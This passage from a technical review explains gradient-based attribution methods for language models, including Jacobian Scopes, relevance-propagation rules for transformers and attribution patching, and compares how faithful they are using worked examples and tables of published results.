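This is the norm of the gradient of v · y, so a single backward pass gives the influence of every token. The framework, Jacobian Scopes, has three versions:

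- In Semantic Scope, v contains the weights that turn y into the target token's logit. The result is the gradient norm for that logit, the counterpart of a saliency map.
- In Fisher Scope, v is the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole predictive distribution most.
- In Temperature Scope, v is the direction of y itself, so the influence is the rate at which the length of y changes. Lengthening y without turning it multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the model more confident.

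Fisher Scope needs a second-order argument. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative. Its gradient at the original input is therefore zero. For a small change δ to a token's embedding, the leading term is

½ δᵀJ_tᵀFJ_tδ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) - ppᵀ)W,

where p is the list of probabilities and W the matrix that turns y into logits. The direction v is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. Since F needs only W and p, the method requires no second derivatives of the network.

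The three versions give different results on the example network. We can treat A and B as a two-word vocabulary, the hidden units as y, and each input as a token with a one-number embedding. At (2, 1), Semantic Scope for A gives (2, 3). Fisher Scope gives (0, 1), which is correct in that only x2 affects the probabilities. Temperature Scope gives (0.71, 0), although x1 has no effect on the network's confidence here. Raising x1 lengthens y but also turns it, and the two effects on the probabilities cancel. Liu and colleagues assume that y's direction stays fixed when they argue that Temperature Scope measures confidence.

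### Case studies and deletion tests

Liu and colleagues applied the methods to LLaMA-3.2, a family of small open models. Semantic Scope attributed the prediction "liberal" mainly to "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South", and they took these results as a sign of possible political bias. In a translation of Dante's *Inferno*, Fisher Scope linked "world" to the Italian "mondo", but linked words in a less literal passage to several source words at once. When the model continued a chaotic time series, Temperature Scope identified earlier stretches that resembled the latest values as the most influential, while for a random walk, recent values mattered more.

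These results are plausible, but the image methods showed that plausibility is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues also replaced the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table gives results for three of their twelve combinations of model and dataset, and more negative scores are better. LAMBADA contains passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context.

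| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | -0.26 | -0.29 | -0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | -1.19 | -1.39 | -1.34 |
| Input times gradient | -1.28 | -1.39 | -1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | -1.30 | -1.34 | -1.06 |
| Fisher Scope | -1.32 | -1.41 | -1.20 |
| Temperature Scope | -1.32 | -1.55 | -0.99 |

The best Scope was significantly better than the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations, but usually by a small margin. The comparison slightly favours the Scopes because it takes the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods on the same passages. With padding tokens instead of zeros, the methods were almost indistinguishable on Gemma-3 1B's translations. They scored between -1.02 and -1.04, while a random ranking scored -0.85.

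Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though neither was given the token that the test would score. Liu and colleagues infer that the likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution. However, as in the occlusion tests on photographs, a map can score well on this test even if it would be the same for a rival answer.

Integrated Gradients, the usual remedy for saturation, has a problem with text because its path starts from all-zero embeddings, which don't resemble real text. Liu and colleagues found that gradients there were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, because attention tends to fall on early positions whatever they contain. In the "liberal" example, this hid the influence of "Columbia", and Integrated Gradients took about twenty times as much computation as Semantic Scope.

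### Backward rules for transformers

The deconvnet's rule was designed for ReLUs and does not apply directly to transformers. Many transformers use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies z by Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution below z. GELU's output can be negative, so the original reason for rectifying the backward signal no longer holds, and there is no sharp boundary between active and inactive units. Transformers also lack the pooling switches that the deconvnet uses to restore positions. In attention, the model computes both the weights and the values they average from the input, so the output depends on products of two quantities that change with the input.

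Normalisation also causes problems for gradient times input. A simplified normalisation layer divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the first output is (0.128, -0.096), and multiplying it by the input gives contributions of 0.384 and -0.384, which sum to zero. The contributions sum to zero for any input because multiplying the vector by a positive number does not change the output. Treating the length, 5, as a constant changes the gradient to (0.2, 0) and the contributions to (0.6, 0), which sum to the first output.

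*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable gradient explanations. Its method, which later papers call CP-LRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by holding the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor constant. The fixed attention weights have a role similar to that of the deconvnet's switches.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that this leaves out how the model arrived at its attention weights. AttnLRP sends half the relevance to the weights and half to the values, and then passes the first half back through the softmax. If input z_i produces output s_i, and R_i is the relevance arriving at that output, the input receives

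z_i × (R_i - s_i × (sum of all R_j)).

The relevance assigned to a softmax's inputs need not add up to the relevance that arrived at its output. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax gives equal positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs.

| Part of the network | Ordinary backpropagation | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, z × Φ(z) | Uses the full derivative | Holds Φ(z) constant |
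| Normalisation | Differentiates the divisor too | Holds the divisor constant |
| Attention | Differentiates weights and values | Holds the weights constant (CP-LRP) or splits relevance equally (AttnLRP) |

The GELU rule multiplies by Φ(z) instead of the derivative, which can reverse the sign. At z = -1, the derivative is about -0.08, but Φ(z) is about 0.16. Such rules add little computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole procedure as the input times a modified gradient, which can be computed in one backward pass.

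LRP methods also require someone to choose a rule for every kind of layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers did not redistribute relevance through MLP blocks. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions ignore positional encoding, the information about each token's position, and so lose part of the relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that automatic differentiation software records, instead of writing rules for whole layers.

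### Whether these rules are faithful

Most of the transformer rules keep negative signals, so the explanation of why guided backpropagation redraws the image does not apply to them. The γ-rule is a partial exception, because it gives extra weight to positive contributions and approaches the positive-only version of LRP as γ grows. Achtibat and colleagues use it in vision transformers to reduce noise, but do not use it in language models.

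The transformer rules also raise doubts because they hold the attention weights constant. Suppose one word makes the model attend to a second word, whose value then determines the answer. The rules credit the second word for that step and not the first, although changing the first might change the answer.

AttnLRP avoids this omission, but because it splits relevance equally, its result depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product x1x2x3 at (2, 3, 4). The table adds gradient times input and Integrated Gradients for comparison.

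| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (x1x2)x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, computed as x1(x2x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Setting one input at a time to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

They also built two small attention networks, without a softmax, that compute the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

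One test on BERT, an older language model, measured how well attributions correlated with the effect of removing one token at a time. On SST, a set of short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

Removing single tokens is an imperfect standard, though. You et al. also removed many tokens in ranked order and measured how well each ranking separated important from unimportant tokens. On IMDB, CP-LRP scored 6.75 and AttnLRP 6.36, while the ranking from single removals scored only 3.14. Ancona et al. found the same conflict between single and multiple removals in images.

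### Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

Researchers also use gradients to find which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour. The direct method, activation patching, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measures the change in the output. A standard test is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "After Ben and Anna went to the park, Ben gave a ball to". The contrasting prompt swaps the two names, and the measured output is usually the difference between the two names' logits.

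Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is the original activation, a' the replacement and M the output, the estimate is

(a' - a) · ∇_a M.

This is the first-order Taylor approximation behind saliency maps, applied to an internal activation and a specific replacement. In the example network, take (2, 1) as the original input, (1, 2) as the contrasting one and S_A as the output, and replace each unit's weighted sum before the ReLU:

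| Unit | Original value | Replacement | Gradient | Estimated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | -1 | 2 | -4 | -2 |
| h2 | 1 | 2 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| h3 | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The estimate misses the effect of h3, which is the largest positive one, because that unit is off at the original input. Replacing the values after the ReLU would make all three estimates exact, since the score is linear in the units' outputs.

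### How well the estimates match measured effects

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated effects of connections between components were only fairly weakly related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and about twice as large. More recent results vary widely between models and tasks.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of measured effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, one attention head with a known role in indirect object identification (IOI) ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching.

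The largest part of the error came from the layers above the component, not from the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang therefore added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

½ δᵀHδ, with δ = a' - a,

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. For large replacements, they split the change into several steps and recomputed the derivatives at each one. The table shows some of the errors in per cent.

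| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction worked well for Llama on IOI but removed little of the error on factual recall. For Pythia on IOI, a single step overshot and doubled the error.

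Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with the coefficients that LRP's modified rules produce. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and the test covered only one task with templated sentences. This is still good evidence for the rules, because it compares them with measured effects rather than a viewer's impression, and it shows that a different coefficient can predict the effect of a large change better than the true derivative does.

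Another approach measures a few effects exactly and uses them to correct the estimates of the others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, and that a component tends to have similar errors on different prompts for the same task. On Gemma-2-9B, measuring 256 neurons per layer and using some of the results to shift the remaining estimates lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects over many factual prompts by 75% to 79%.

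Good results on language models may not transfer to other systems. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots. One type of change to the instructions had the largest positive estimated effect but a negative measured effect.

### Screening and debugging

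Given these errors, first-order estimates are most safely used to choose which components to test. *Weight Patching* (2026), which traces behaviours to particular weights, uses such estimates to screen every attention head and neuron but relies on exact interventions for its conclusions. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses attribution patching to find the layers behind particular reasoning behaviours.

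The same approach works for image classifiers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each hidden channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the top class score. They mainly used Integrated Gradients, because activation times gradient at a single point is prone to noise. They then grouped channels that contributed together and tested the groups by switching channels off. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely linked to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Groups based on contributions were better for targeting a single class than groups based on activations, because a strongly active channel may lower the score or not affect it.

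Surveys give attribution a similar, limited role. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* lists debugging, such as finding a spurious correlation a model has learned, among the main benefits of explanation methods, but warns that explanations produced after training may not match the model's true reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate saliency methods from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal mechanisms. They count false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic work.
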